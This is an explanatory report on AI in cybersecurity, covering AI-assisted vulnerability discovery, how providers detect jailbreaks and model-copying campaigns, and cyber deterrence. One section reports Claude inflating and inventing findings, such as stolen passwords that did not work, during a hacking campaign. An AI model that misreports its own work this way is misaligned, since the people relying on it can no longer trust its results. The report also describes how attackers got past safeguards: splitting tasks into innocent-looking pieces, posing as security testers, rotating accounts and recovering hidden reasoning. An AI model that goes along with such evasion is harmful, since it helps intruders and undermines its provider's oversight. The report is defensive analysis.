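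Mozilla's work on the Firefox browser is the best example of AI helping defenders. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in two weeks, 14 of them serious. Mozilla later found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version after a search with Mythos Preview, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems. AISI used several models to search a test version of its own research platform and found a setting that would have let intruders impersonate other users.

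Defenders can also protect against flaws, including ones nobody has found, by blocking outsiders' access to code they don't need to reach. Anthropic had Claude look for such code in 25 open-source projects. In OpenSSH, a program for secure remote access, people who had not logged in could reach 4,500 lines of experimental code for a feature that was switched off by default. The developers' next version put about 20% of the code out of these users' reach, according to TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*.

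AI companies can automate attacks on their own safeguards, as OpenAI did before releasing GPT-5.6. They can run millions of attempts privately and repeat them after every change. Outside attackers have to practise either on the live service, where the company can see their attempts, or on a substitute model.

Models can also read far more logs and alerts than a security team can. The NCSC has proposed a national "Cyber Shield", in which some AI agents look for weaknesses and others respond to attacks as they happen. In Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout supports the idea but warns that a wrong defensive action in places such as hospitals can do as much damage as an attack.

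Defenders' most lasting gain could come from mathematical proofs. A proof that a program behaves as specified rules out every attack that would make it behave otherwise, including attacks nobody has thought of. Such proofs have taken too much expert labour for most software, but AI makes that labour cheaper too. Cryptography Engineering notes that people still have to check that the theorem matches what they meant. The security of a data centre that protects model weights depends on a few small components, so proofs for those components could be worth the effort even against states.

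Even the HAWK attack can count as a success for defenders, because it exposed the weakness before anyone relied on the scheme. If defenders find most flaws first and build systems where one mistake doesn't let an intruder into everything else, attackers will gain less and less for their effort.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

Finding a flaw helps a defender only if somebody fixes it. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, in which makers of important software use Mythos to search their own code for flaws. Anthropic also searches open-source software and reports the flaws it finds to each project's maintainers. Anthropic (2026) publishes the results on a dashboard, and KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compares them with a critical count by the security company VulnCheck.

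| Stage, as of November 2, 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found in open-source software | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers, in 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Known to have a published fix | 629 |
| Marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public list | 217 |

Maintainers have fixed about one in eight of the flaws reported to them, if the count includes flaws they repaired without replying to Anthropic. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) uses a smaller count that leaves those repairs out, which gives about one in 23. It notes that this count grew by only 15 in two months, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws. Neither count includes what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products. Even by the larger count, about 4,450 reported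 flaws have no known fix.

Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* says the main bottleneck is people's capacity to check and report flaws and to design and deploy patches. Outside firms judged 94.2% of the findings they checked to be valid, but that rate does not cover the roughly 31,000 they did not check. The valid findings also include duplicates and flaws that maintainers choose not to fix.

The curl project, which maintains a widely used program for transferring data, fared much worse. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports from Anthropic, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. VulnCheck counted 34 published reports by early November. The project had rejected 19 of them as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as minor, and it had not yet assessed the other nine. A maintainer has to examine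 each report because any of them might be serious, whereas an attacker can discard a false lead as soon as the attack fails.

Projects do better when somebody checks the reports first. KIberblick runs a much smaller AI search and verifies every flaw before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it has reported in 15 projects. But checking takes time, which limits how many flaws a searcher can report. Mozilla could fix hundreds of flaws quickly because it has a paid security team, which many open-source projects lack.

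Users then have to install the fix. The NCSC expects a "patch wave" of urgent updates and warns that some old systems cannot be updated and need replacing, according to Computer Weekly's *UK's NCSC warns of ‘wave of patches’*. Haigh wants organisations to deal with flaws in internet-facing systems within hours. But according to Anthropic's early figures, serious flaws found by Mythos took about two weeks on average just to get a patch. Attackers can also use a published patch to find the flaw, which puts anyone who has not installed the patch at greater risk.

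Delays in patching matter because others can find the same flaws. Australia's cyber security agency says researchers have reproduced many of Mythos's discoveries with cheap open-weight models, according to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*. A state might also steal the list of unfixed flaws. Nick Reese, who teaches at New York University, told IT Brew that his first reaction to Glasswing was that its database would be a big target. A thief would get the results of thousands of expert searches.

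There is little sign so far that attackers are using flaws discovered by AI. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic and found evidence of exploitation for only two. This weakens the claim that AI discoveries lead quickly to attacks, but states could be exploiting some of the flaws secretly, and the count excludes flaws that are not yet in the catalogue.

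### Software flaws and weaknesses in models

Programmers can usually trace a software flaw to particular lines of code, and correcting those lines removes the flaw from every updated copy. A model's willingness to give harmful help depends on billions of learned numbers, so there are no such lines to correct. The developer can train the model to refuse one jailbreak, but another wording may exploit the same weakness. The Go-playing program KataGo was trained to resist earlier attacks and still lost to retrained attackers, and AISI expects the same problem with GPT-5.6.

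Defenders are therefore less likely to fix every jailbreak than every software flaw. Anthropic found some overlap between jailbreaks, which gives some hope, but nobody knows how many underlying weaknesses a model has, and a new model may bring new ones. The automated attack developed by Davies and colleagues can show a company where its classifiers fail, but a hostile agency could build something similar and keep the results secret.

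Unlike most software makers, companies that run closed models can protect every customer at once by updating a classifier on their own servers, without waiting for each customer to install a patch. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do this, because people who have downloaded the model can keep using the old copy.

Proofs are most useful for the software around a model. Programmers can prove that an agent never sends a file to an unapproved address, or that code in a data centre handles encryption keys correctly. They cannot prove that a chatbot's answers are harmless without a formal definition of harm. AI therefore strengthens strict limits on agents and the protection of model weights more clearly than it strengthens filters.

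### What would show which side gains more

Repeated searches of the same code would show whether defenders are running out of flaws to fix. Mythos found about twelve times as many flaws in Firefox as Opus 4.6 had in an earlier search, so it found many that the older model had missed. Defenders are gaining if later models find few new flaws in code that Mozilla has already searched and repaired, but if each new model finds hundreds more, whoever gets the next one first will keep finding flaws to exploit.

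Defenders also need to know how long it takes, after an AI model first finds a flaw, for most users to install the fix. They could compare that with the time an attacker needs to find the same flaw using an open-weight model. Published figures mostly cover the number of flaws found and patches written, which give little indication of how many systems are still exposed.

AISI plans a new version of Zero Energy with stronger isolation and two starting points, one inside the network and one outside, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The new version would better test the balance between attackers and defenders if a security team with its own AI tools defended the network. AISI could then measure the cost of each successful intrusion, including the cost of failed attempts, and repeat the test as both sides get better models to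 see whether that cost rises, which would favour the defender.

Reports from victims would show whether expert attacks are still scarce outside the laboratory. If 50-person firms start to suffer intrusions that are tailored to their systems and exploit previously unknown flaws, expert attacks have become cheap enough to use on almost anyone. For AI safeguards, the comparable measure is the cost of finding a new universal jailbreak after each repair. If that cost keeps rising even for attackers with the latest models, automated testing is helping defenders more than attackers.

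## Whether defenders can notice an attack in preparation and respond in time

A company can repair a safeguard only after it learns that somebody can get past it. *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr and colleagues, tested defences against attackers who had studied them, but did not test how defenders could then respond. A provider that runs its own model can monitor traffic for attacks and respond by closing the attacker's accounts, retraining its classifiers or switching the model off. These responses help only if the provider notices the attack before the attacker gets what they want.

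Davies (2025), the head of AISI's safeguards team, wrote in *Safeguards in 2025+* that preventing jailbreaks forever would probably be too hard. Davies thought it more realistic to make lasting access difficult by finding each jailbreak quickly and training the model to resist it.

### What a provider can see and do

Providers can seldom identify an attacker from a single conversation. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, which any customer might send. But when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts, somebody is probably collecting material to train another model. Providers therefore use software to search many conversations at once for repetitive wording or large numbers of requests about one narrow subject, and investigators follow up what it flags.

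One blocked request can also uncover a larger operation. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a user's request for help with a grant application. A military institute was to carry out the proposed research, which could have made the chikungunya virus spread more easily, so Anthropic investigated further. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company does not sell it.

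Investigators need records for this work. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, and admits that this policy has real drawbacks with customers. The platform in the chikungunya case had hidden its users' messages by routing them through a service that kept no records.

Providers also try to work out which accounts belong together. They compare internet addresses, payment methods, timing and the technical details attached to each request. Suppose a jailbreak works on 1% of attempts, and the company closes an account after ten attempts. An attacker with one account has a chance of success of

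1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.10

With 30 accounts that the company treats as unrelated, the attacker gets 300 attempts and a 95% chance of success. If the company realises that one team runs all 30 and closes them all after the first ten attempts, the chance falls back to about 10%.

Defenders usually respond by banning accounts. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, which it had found through automated safeguards and its own investigations. But a banned user can return under a new identity. After Anthropic closed the accounts linked to the biology platform, the operator was back within days, and within weeks was developing the platform using subscriptions under new identities.

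A provider can make replacement accounts harder to get by asking for proof of identity. Anthropic may do so when an account seems to be reselling Claude or operating from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail the check. Thieves can avoid the check by using somebody else's account. In spring 2026, a hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the attack traffic was mixed with the real owners' traffic.

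A stricter option is to offer the most dangerous abilities only to vetted users. Anthropic now thinks this is the only safe way to provide its most advanced biological abilities, because a classifier cannot distinguish an expert who wants to make a medicine from one who wants to make a poison. But vetting makes the approved organisations targets. A Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days with the stated goal of reaching an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic says every attempt to reach it failed.

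Bug bounties can warn a company about a weakness before anyone misuses it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced a bounty programme for hacking jailbreaks and a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. But a bounty reveals only the weaknesses that finders choose to report, and some people who collect bounties also commit crimes. One criminal whom Anthropic investigated claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from companies that the criminal had also broken into and extorted.

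Once a company knows of a jailbreak, it can add examples to a classifier's training data and put the new version on its servers.

### How attackers hide their preparation

Commercial resellers do much of the hiding for attackers. They run large networks of false accounts and replace any that the provider bans. Anthropic found one network that managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed its customers' traffic. The bounty hunters who tested Anthropic's 2026 classifiers made about 198,000 attempts. Spread over 20,000 accounts, that would be about ten attempts per account, which few providers would notice without linking the accounts.

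Providers cannot see attackers practise on an open-weight model, but this practice helps only if the attack also works on the real target. FAR.AI's leaderboard suggests that attacks often do not transfer from weak models to strong ones, since most of its red-teamer's attacks worked against Grok 4.5 but none worked against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Attackers targeting a well-defended model will therefore probably need to run their final experiments on the live service, where the provider might notice them.

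Noticing an attack in preparation may not be enough to stop it. Anthropic describes a laboratory that sent it more than 12,000 trial requests, each using a different technique to extract Claude's private reasoning. Nearly all failed, but the laboratory then used the few successful techniques in a larger campaign.

Attackers can do some of their preparation without giving the provider anything to flag. Resellers save their customers' conversations with Claude and sell them to companies that want training data. Anthropic says that the Chinese company SenseTime bought such transcripts. SenseTime did not have to open any accounts or send Claude any prompts to get that part of its data.

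### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign by hackers it links to the Chinese state. They had targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

The hackers built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. People chose the targets, and the system gave separate copies of Claude small jobs that each looked innocent. The hackers also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences. They mostly used free, widely available hacking tools, and mainly built software to connect these tools to Claude.

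Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work. In one sequence it describes, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and getting into the network, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours copying a database and sorting its contents by intelligence value, and a person spent five to twenty minutes approving what to take. At its busiest, the system made several requests a second, far faster than a person could by hand.

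This sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect the campaign. Anthropic gives no starting date, so nobody outside the company can tell how long the campaign had run. In the ten days after detection, the company worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and notified victims and the authorities. It also improved its hacking classifiers and began developing systems to spot autonomous attacks earlier.

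A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Against one technology company, the hackers had Claude search internal databases and pick out proprietary information. Detection therefore came after the thefts had begun. By Anthropic's timings, an intrusion could go from first scan to stolen data within about a day, while the investigation took ten days. There is evidence that the hackers passed their access to other teams once they had the intelligence they wanted, and banning Claude accounts would not have removed those teams from the victims' networks.

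Claude's mistakes slowed the hackers down. It often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting stolen passwords that did not work, so people had to check its results. These mistakes protected the targets only by accident, and later models will probably make fewer of them.

Outsiders have little evidence against which to check this account. Anthropic named none of the victims and published no technical traces, such as the hackers' internet addresses, although it did publish some for several operations in its September 2026 report. It could see only the hackers' use of Claude, and it did not publicly explain why it blamed a Chinese state group. It also used the case to argue that security teams should adopt AI, which it sells. None of this makes the account false, but Anthropic is the only source for the number of successes and the 80–90% figure.

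The speed of the requests made this campaign easy to notice. A group that cared more about secrecy could slow its system down, divide the work among unrelated accounts and use several companies' models, so that each provider saw only part of the activity.

### Copying Claude through queries

The copying campaigns lasted much longer, which gave Anthropic more chances to notice them. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distillation in February 2026, and Alibaba in June. Anthropic said the Alibaba campaign was the largest such campaign it had seen, with more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. Anthropic's September report added more companies and larger numbers.

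| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported later |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure given |
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 28.8 million from April 22 to June 5 (June letter); over 151 million from May to July (September report) |
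| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

Anthropic noticed the February campaigns because their prompts differed from normal use in volume, structure and subject. DeepSeek's accounts sent matching traffic at coordinated times and shared payment methods. Anthropic used request metadata to trace some of the activity to particular DeepSeek researchers, and other metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. In some cases, other companies had seen the same people on their own services.

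Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Investigators can learn a lot by watching an active campaign, but the attacker keeps collecting data in the meantime.

The June figures show that each account can look ordinary. If Alibaba spread its traffic evenly, each of the 25,000 accounts sent about 26 messages a day, as a busy customer might. Alibaba later concentrated its traffic, and at the peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million messages a day, an average of up to about 850 each. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another.

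Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek also secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and saved the exchanges for training. These requests would be as varied as those of any other customers, so a search for repetitive prompts would be less likely to find them.

Anthropic has tried both to block the accounts and to make the copied answers less useful. Claude now shows only a summary of its reasoning, because the full version is more useful as training material. DeepSeek and Moonshot found a way to recover the full reasoning, and Anthropic is working on stronger protection. Zhipu stopped trying to copy Fable 5's hacking skills because the safeguards interfered, but its staff moved to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's model, whose safeguards they considered weaker.

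Copying evidently continued on a large scale after the first disclosure. Anthropic attributed about 80 times as many exchanges to DeepSeek in two weeks of July as it had reported in total in February. Part of the increase may reflect better detection, since Anthropic can count only the exchanges it attributes to a company. The counts also cover different periods, and the two for Alibaba overlap, so adding them together would count some exchanges twice.

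#### Replies and doubts

Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters and had not replied to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The Global Times article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute. Tian called distillation a common industry technique and the accusation an attempt to hold back China's progress.

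China's Commerce Ministry replied in July, after US officials threatened sanctions over Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3. It said that the accusations of distillation lacked evidence and applied a double standard, because many US companies had distilled Chinese models (translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the ministry rejected the charge while also arguing that companies in both countries commonly practise distillation.

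Some American specialists doubted that copying could explain Kimi K3's quality. Fable 5 had been back on sale only since July 1, and Moonshot released K3 on July 16. Braden Hancock, a co-founder of Snorkel AI, said that nobody could collect that much data, train a model and release it in two weeks (SiliconANGLE, 2026). This is a good objection to the claim that K3 was copied from Fable, but it doesn't affect Anthropic's account of the queries, most of which went to older Claude models over several months.

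Anthropic also had its own interests, since it was asking Congress to penalise Chinese competitors while preparing to sell shares to the public (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*). But the publicity also had drawbacks. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, expected investors to worry mainly that a company whose product others could copy would struggle to stay profitable. Critics could also point out that music publishers were suing Anthropic for training Claude on song lyrics without a licence. Lichtenberg (2026) placed the February accusations in a long debate about what counts as fraud and what is standard industry practice.

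On September 8, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the country's cybersecurity agency backed the accusations in a joint warning. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said the campaigns dated back to at least late 2024 and had also targeted GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. CyberScoop reported that the agencies called these campaigns the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy. Their warning makes it more likely that large-scale copying took place, but the US government is not neutral because it is a party to the dispute.

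An attacker that uses several companies' models is easier to identify if the companies share information. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share information about copying of their models, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. Anthropic believes US competition law still makes this sharing harder than it should be, and has asked Congress to help.

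### The repair of Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic had to repair a safeguard under pressure from the US government. It had released two versions of one model on June 9. The public version, Fable 5, had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which went to a small group of trusted organisations, had fewer. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws, even though its safeguards should have stopped it from doing so. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

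The government learned of Amazon's report and on June 12 banned foreign nationals from using either version. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both versions for everybody. The government let some US organisations back onto Mythos on June 26 and lifted the restrictions on June 30. Fable returned the next day.

During those 18 days, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during everyday programming, though Anthropic didn't say how much more often. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had complained that Fable was too restrictive even before the new classifier.

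Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor. Weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws when Anthropic gave them the same task. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic said the technique had allowed only routine defensive work, which the safeguards blocked as a precaution, and none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. It also said that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

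The government made little of its reasoning public. Anthropic said the order gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. Freifeld reported that officials feared military intelligence services in China and other countries could use the models. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the administration also worried that hostile users could get around the safeguards. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* points out that the safeguards were supposed to block this kind of search for flaws and had failed within days of the release.

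Anthropic has the better case about what Amazon's researchers obtained, since other models could produce the same results. But this does not show how far a hostile team could have developed the technique. Fable and Mythos are the same model underneath, so only the safeguards keep Fable's users from abilities that Anthropic considers too dangerous to sell freely. A government that fears a foreign intelligence service might reasonably treat even a narrow bypass as a warning. It is much more doubtful that this justified cutting off every customer, and relations between the company and the administration were already bad.

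Responding was easier in this episode than it would be in most real attacks. Friendly researchers found the weakness, so the company did not have to detect it in its own traffic. Both versions were offline for most of the repair, so nobody could exploit the weakness during that time. A company that kept selling its model would be exposed until the repair was finished. The 99% figure also applies only to the technique in Amazon's report, and an attacker who revised it might do better against the new classifier.

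Still, the provider of a closed model could switch it off everywhere within hours and replace its safeguards in under three weeks. Anthropic now says it will start putting temporary protections in place for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity.

### One success or continued access

A fast response helps most against attackers who need access to a model for a long time. Anthropic estimates that a novice trying to make a biological weapon would need help for months, and that a company trying to copy a model needs millions of answers from it. Each day without access delays these attackers, and each fix to the defences may force them to find a new method.

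How much a ban delays them depends on how quickly they can return. Suppose a set of accounts works for L days before the provider closes it, and the attacker takes R days to replace it. Then

share of the time with access = L ÷ (L + R)

If a provider takes 30 days to detect and ban an attacker's accounts, and the attacker takes three days to replace them, the attacker has access 91% of the time. If the provider cuts detection to three days, the share falls to 50%, and at one day it is 25%. But an attacker with a second set of accounts ready, as Alibaba reportedly had, cuts replacement time to nearly zero and keeps almost continuous access. Faster bans then achieve little unless the provider can link the spare accounts to the first set or make new ones hard to obtain.

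Attackers may also switch to other models. The operator of the biology platform changed its software to send requests to more permissive models when Claude would refuse them, so its customers lost some of Claude's help but could continue their work.

When an attacker needs to succeed only once, the provider usually has to stop the attempt itself. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group used AI to go from one stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. If the provider had banned them the next morning, the victim's data might already have been gone. A ban could also come too late to stop a prompt injection that makes a ministry's assistant send out the ministry's emails.

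A late discovery can still limit the damage. The provider can warn the victim, who can then change passwords and remove the intruder. The provider can also repair the weakness before the attacker uses it on someone else. These steps help a great deal against criminals who need many victims, but little against an intelligence service that wanted only one ministry's files and already has them.

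## Whether well-resourced attackers can be deterred

A government that cannot reliably stop a foreign intelligence service's attacks may still try to deter them by convincing the service that attacking would do it more harm than good. Officials trained in the nuclear age hoped that threats would work against hackers too. Threats have had some effect on criminals and may help explain why major powers rarely use hacking to destroy things, but they have done much less to stop states from stealing information and money.

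### Four ways to discourage an attacker

Deterrence by denial makes an attack look unlikely to succeed or too expensive to try. Filters, narrow permissions and guarded data centres can all do this. Deterrence by punishment threatens the attacker with harm afterwards, such as prison, sanctions or a counterattack.

The Harvard political scientist Joseph Nye adds two other means of deterrence in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017). The first is entanglement, where a successful attack would also hurt the attacker. If China shut down the US power grid, for example, it would damage an economy that its own depends on. Nye also gives an example from finance. In 2009 the Chinese military urged its government to sell dollars to punish the United States for arming Taiwan, but the central bank pointed out how much China would lose, and the government sided with the bank.

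The other means is norms. A state that breaks these shared rules damages its reputation. Nye doubts that states could ban hacking tools as they banned chemical weapons, because the same program may be legitimate or malicious depending on who uses it. He thinks a taboo on attacking certain targets, such as civilian infrastructure in peacetime, is more promising. A United Nations expert group supported such restraints in 2015.

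| Means | Whom it can influence | Where it is weak | Does the defender need to know who attacked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | States and criminals | Attackers who stay hidden or out of reach | Yes |
| Denial | Criminals and small states | Intelligence services of major powers | No |
| Entanglement | Major states with much to lose, such as China | Isolated states, such as North Korea | No |
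| Norms | Mainly major states | States that care little about their reputation | To some degree |

Nye also mentions a penalty that works even when the attacker is unknown. If the victim publishes the attacker's code, software makers can fix the flaws it exploits, and an expensive secret tool becomes worthless. An AI company that finds and patches a secret jailbreak imposes a similar loss, even if it never learns who developed it.

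### Adding punishment to the formula

The earlier condition for a worthwhile attack compared the expected gain with the cost of developing and using it. Punishment adds one more cost:

n × p × V > D + n × c + q × F

Here q is the chance that the defender identifies the attacker, and F is the resulting penalty. The table below reuses the invented figures for a criminal group with 20 victims and a state with one target. In this example, the criminals have a 5% chance of being identified and would pay $1 million to avoid the resulting prison sentences. The state has a 50% chance of being identified, and the resulting sanctions would cost it $1 million.

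| Attacker | Expected gain | Cost of the attack | Expected penalty (q × F) | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group, before the new filter | $100,000 | $40,500 | $50,000 | $9,500 |
| Criminal group, after the new filter | $100,000 | $90,000 | $50,000 | −$40,000 |
| State, after the new filter | $5 million | $550,000 | $500,000 | $3.95 million |

Neither the filter nor the threat of prison would stop the criminals on its own. They would still make $10,000 with only the filter in place and $9,500 with only the threat, but they would lose money if they faced both. Nye makes the same point about states, arguing that effective defence and the threat of punishment can together influence an attacker who would get through the defence.

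The state in this example would attack anyway. With a 50% chance of being identified, it would have to expect a penalty of more than $8.9 million before the operation lost money. Governments can easily impose sanctions that cost far more than that, but they seldom do so over one ministry's emails. The people who order an attack also may not bear the penalty. Nye notes that Iran's Revolutionary Guards and its foreign ministry may judge the same risk differently.

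F includes only the additional harm that the attack would bring on the attacker. A country already under heavy sanctions for its nuclear weapons has little more to lose by stealing, even if it is certain to be blamed.

### Mickens and Joyce on state attackers

Some practitioners doubt that ordinary defenders should worry about states. *This World of Ours*, a comic essay James Mickens (2014) wrote while at Microsoft Research, divides all threats into "Mossad" (Israel's foreign intelligence service) and "not-Mossad". Mickens argues that a good password and some care with strange emails will probably be enough against not-Mossad, but that nothing will help against Mossad, for which he jokingly suggests magical amulets. In his example, Mossad gets around a target's encryption by replacing the target's phone with a piece of uranium shaped like a phone.

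Mickens was mocking researchers who design elaborate defences against far-fetched enemies while ordinary people still struggle to choose a password. But his joke contains a serious argument that a state with enough interest in one person will go around any defence it can't break.

Two years later, Rob Joyce gave a public talk, *Disrupting Nation State Hackers* (2016), with advice on stopping hackers like his own staff. He was chief of Tailored Access Operations, the part of the US National Security Agency (NSA) that broke into foreign networks. His staff worked in six stages: they studied the target, got in, made sure they could stay, installed their tools, moved through the network and collected the data. According to The Register's *NSA's top hacking boss explains how to protect your network* (2016), Joyce thought people overrated secret software flaws. He said attackers could usually get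 into a large company through patience and focus instead, with less risk.

Joyce recommended that defenders learn exactly what is on their network, install updates promptly, allow only approved programs to run, limit each user's permissions and read their logs. These measures are standard, but many organisations neglect them. When NSA testers returned to a network two years after reporting its weaknesses, they often found them unfixed.

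Mickens and Joyce would both have defenders start with basic precautions, and neither promises that these will keep out a determined state. Joyce said his unit would "poke and poke and wait and wait until we get in". Mickens jokes that a defender can do nothing useful against Mossad, but Joyce thought the same precautions that stop criminals also make a state's work harder.

Joyce and Mickens disagree partly because they imagine different operations. An agency that wants to get into any one of ten defence suppliers will probably choose the easiest, so a supplier that follows Joyce's advice may escape. An agency that wants the files of one particular ministry has no other target to choose, and it will spend as much as it needs to. Mickens is closer to the truth about the second case, though Joyce's measures may still delay the agency or force it to use methods it would rather keep secret.

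Joyce's advice also calls for some caution, because he had reasons to play down the NSA's secret tools and spoke before AI could find unknown flaws in hardened software. If such flaws are now much easier to find, states may rely on them more often. His recommendation to run only approved programs has held up better, and the draft SL5 standard for data centres includes a stricter version of it.

### Why states often escape punishment

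A government has to know whom to punish. Attackers can send their traffic through servers in several countries, use criminals as proxies or imitate another group's methods. Nye describes an attack on the bank JPMorgan Chase that stole 76 million addresses. Many people blamed Russia, but US prosecutors later charged a criminal gang led by two Israelis and an American. Even when investigators correctly identify the attackers, the government may need to know more before punishing them. Sakellariadis argues in *Extending the 'Attribution Problem'* that the time this analysis takes discourages states from relying on punishment.

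Governments may also know who carried out an attack but be unwilling to reveal their evidence. After North Korea attacked Sony Pictures in 2014, the US government at first withheld much of its evidence, and many technical experts doubted the accusation. The doubts eased after a leak suggested that American spies had been inside North Korea's networks, but the leak also exposed a valuable source of intelligence.

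When a defender is unsure who attacked it, frequent attacks by one state can encourage others to attack. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* models this mathematically, with one defender, several possible attackers and signals that may point to the wrong one. Sandeep Baliga, who helped develop the model, explains in Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* that if Russia often hacks the United States, the United States becomes more likely to blame Russia for any later attack. China or France can then attack with less fear of retaliation. So a state that punishes only its most notorious enemy may face more attacks from others.

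Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, points out that attackers can never be confident of staying hidden, and that this risk makes deterrence possible. Attackers who want to force a concession also have to reveal what they want, which narrows the list of suspects. Spies give no such clue because they make no demands.

Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, argued in 2015 that "deterrence works where it is needed most, yet it usually fails everywhere else," because attackers become easier to identify as the stakes rise. A small attack may not be worth investigating, but a government will use its best analysts, spies and allies to find out who blacked out a city. Serious attacks also tend to be more complex, take longer to prepare and involve more people and tools, which gives the attackers more chances to make mistakes that identify them.

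Identifying attackers does little to deter them if nobody can reach them. In May 2014, the United States charged five Chinese military officers with stealing trade secrets. The officers were in China, which would not hand them over and responded to the charges by boycotting a joint committee on hacking.

A harsher response may provoke worse retaliation. Richard Clarke and Robert Knake, whom Nye cites, thought the United States should perhaps be afraid to start a large exchange of cyberattacks because it depends so heavily on computers. In September 2016, President Obama reportedly warned Vladimir Putin about Russian interference in the US election, and his administration sent another warning through a hotline eight days before the vote. Russian hacking seemed to slow, and the administration called this a success. Critics replied that Russia had already achieved its main goals. The administration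 could have acted earlier, but it had to judge how far Russia might escalate.

Governments also hesitate to punish spying because they all spy. Most serious intrusions collect information rather than destroy anything, and the United States could hardly treat all such intrusions as acts of war while Joyce's unit was carrying out its own. It tried to distinguish spying for national security, which it accepted, from stealing secrets to help companies, which it did not.

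### Constant contest instead of threats

Some strategists, including Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett in *Deterrence is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017), therefore think deterrence is the wrong goal. In *Toward a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017), a summary of the article, Fischerkeller explains that deterrence tries to prevent contact between opponents by threatening force. Two armies can stay on their own sides of a border, but connected networks have no such border, so opponents are always in contact. The networks also keep changing, which creates new openings. Under these conditions, a state that waits to retaliate loses ground to states that keep acting.

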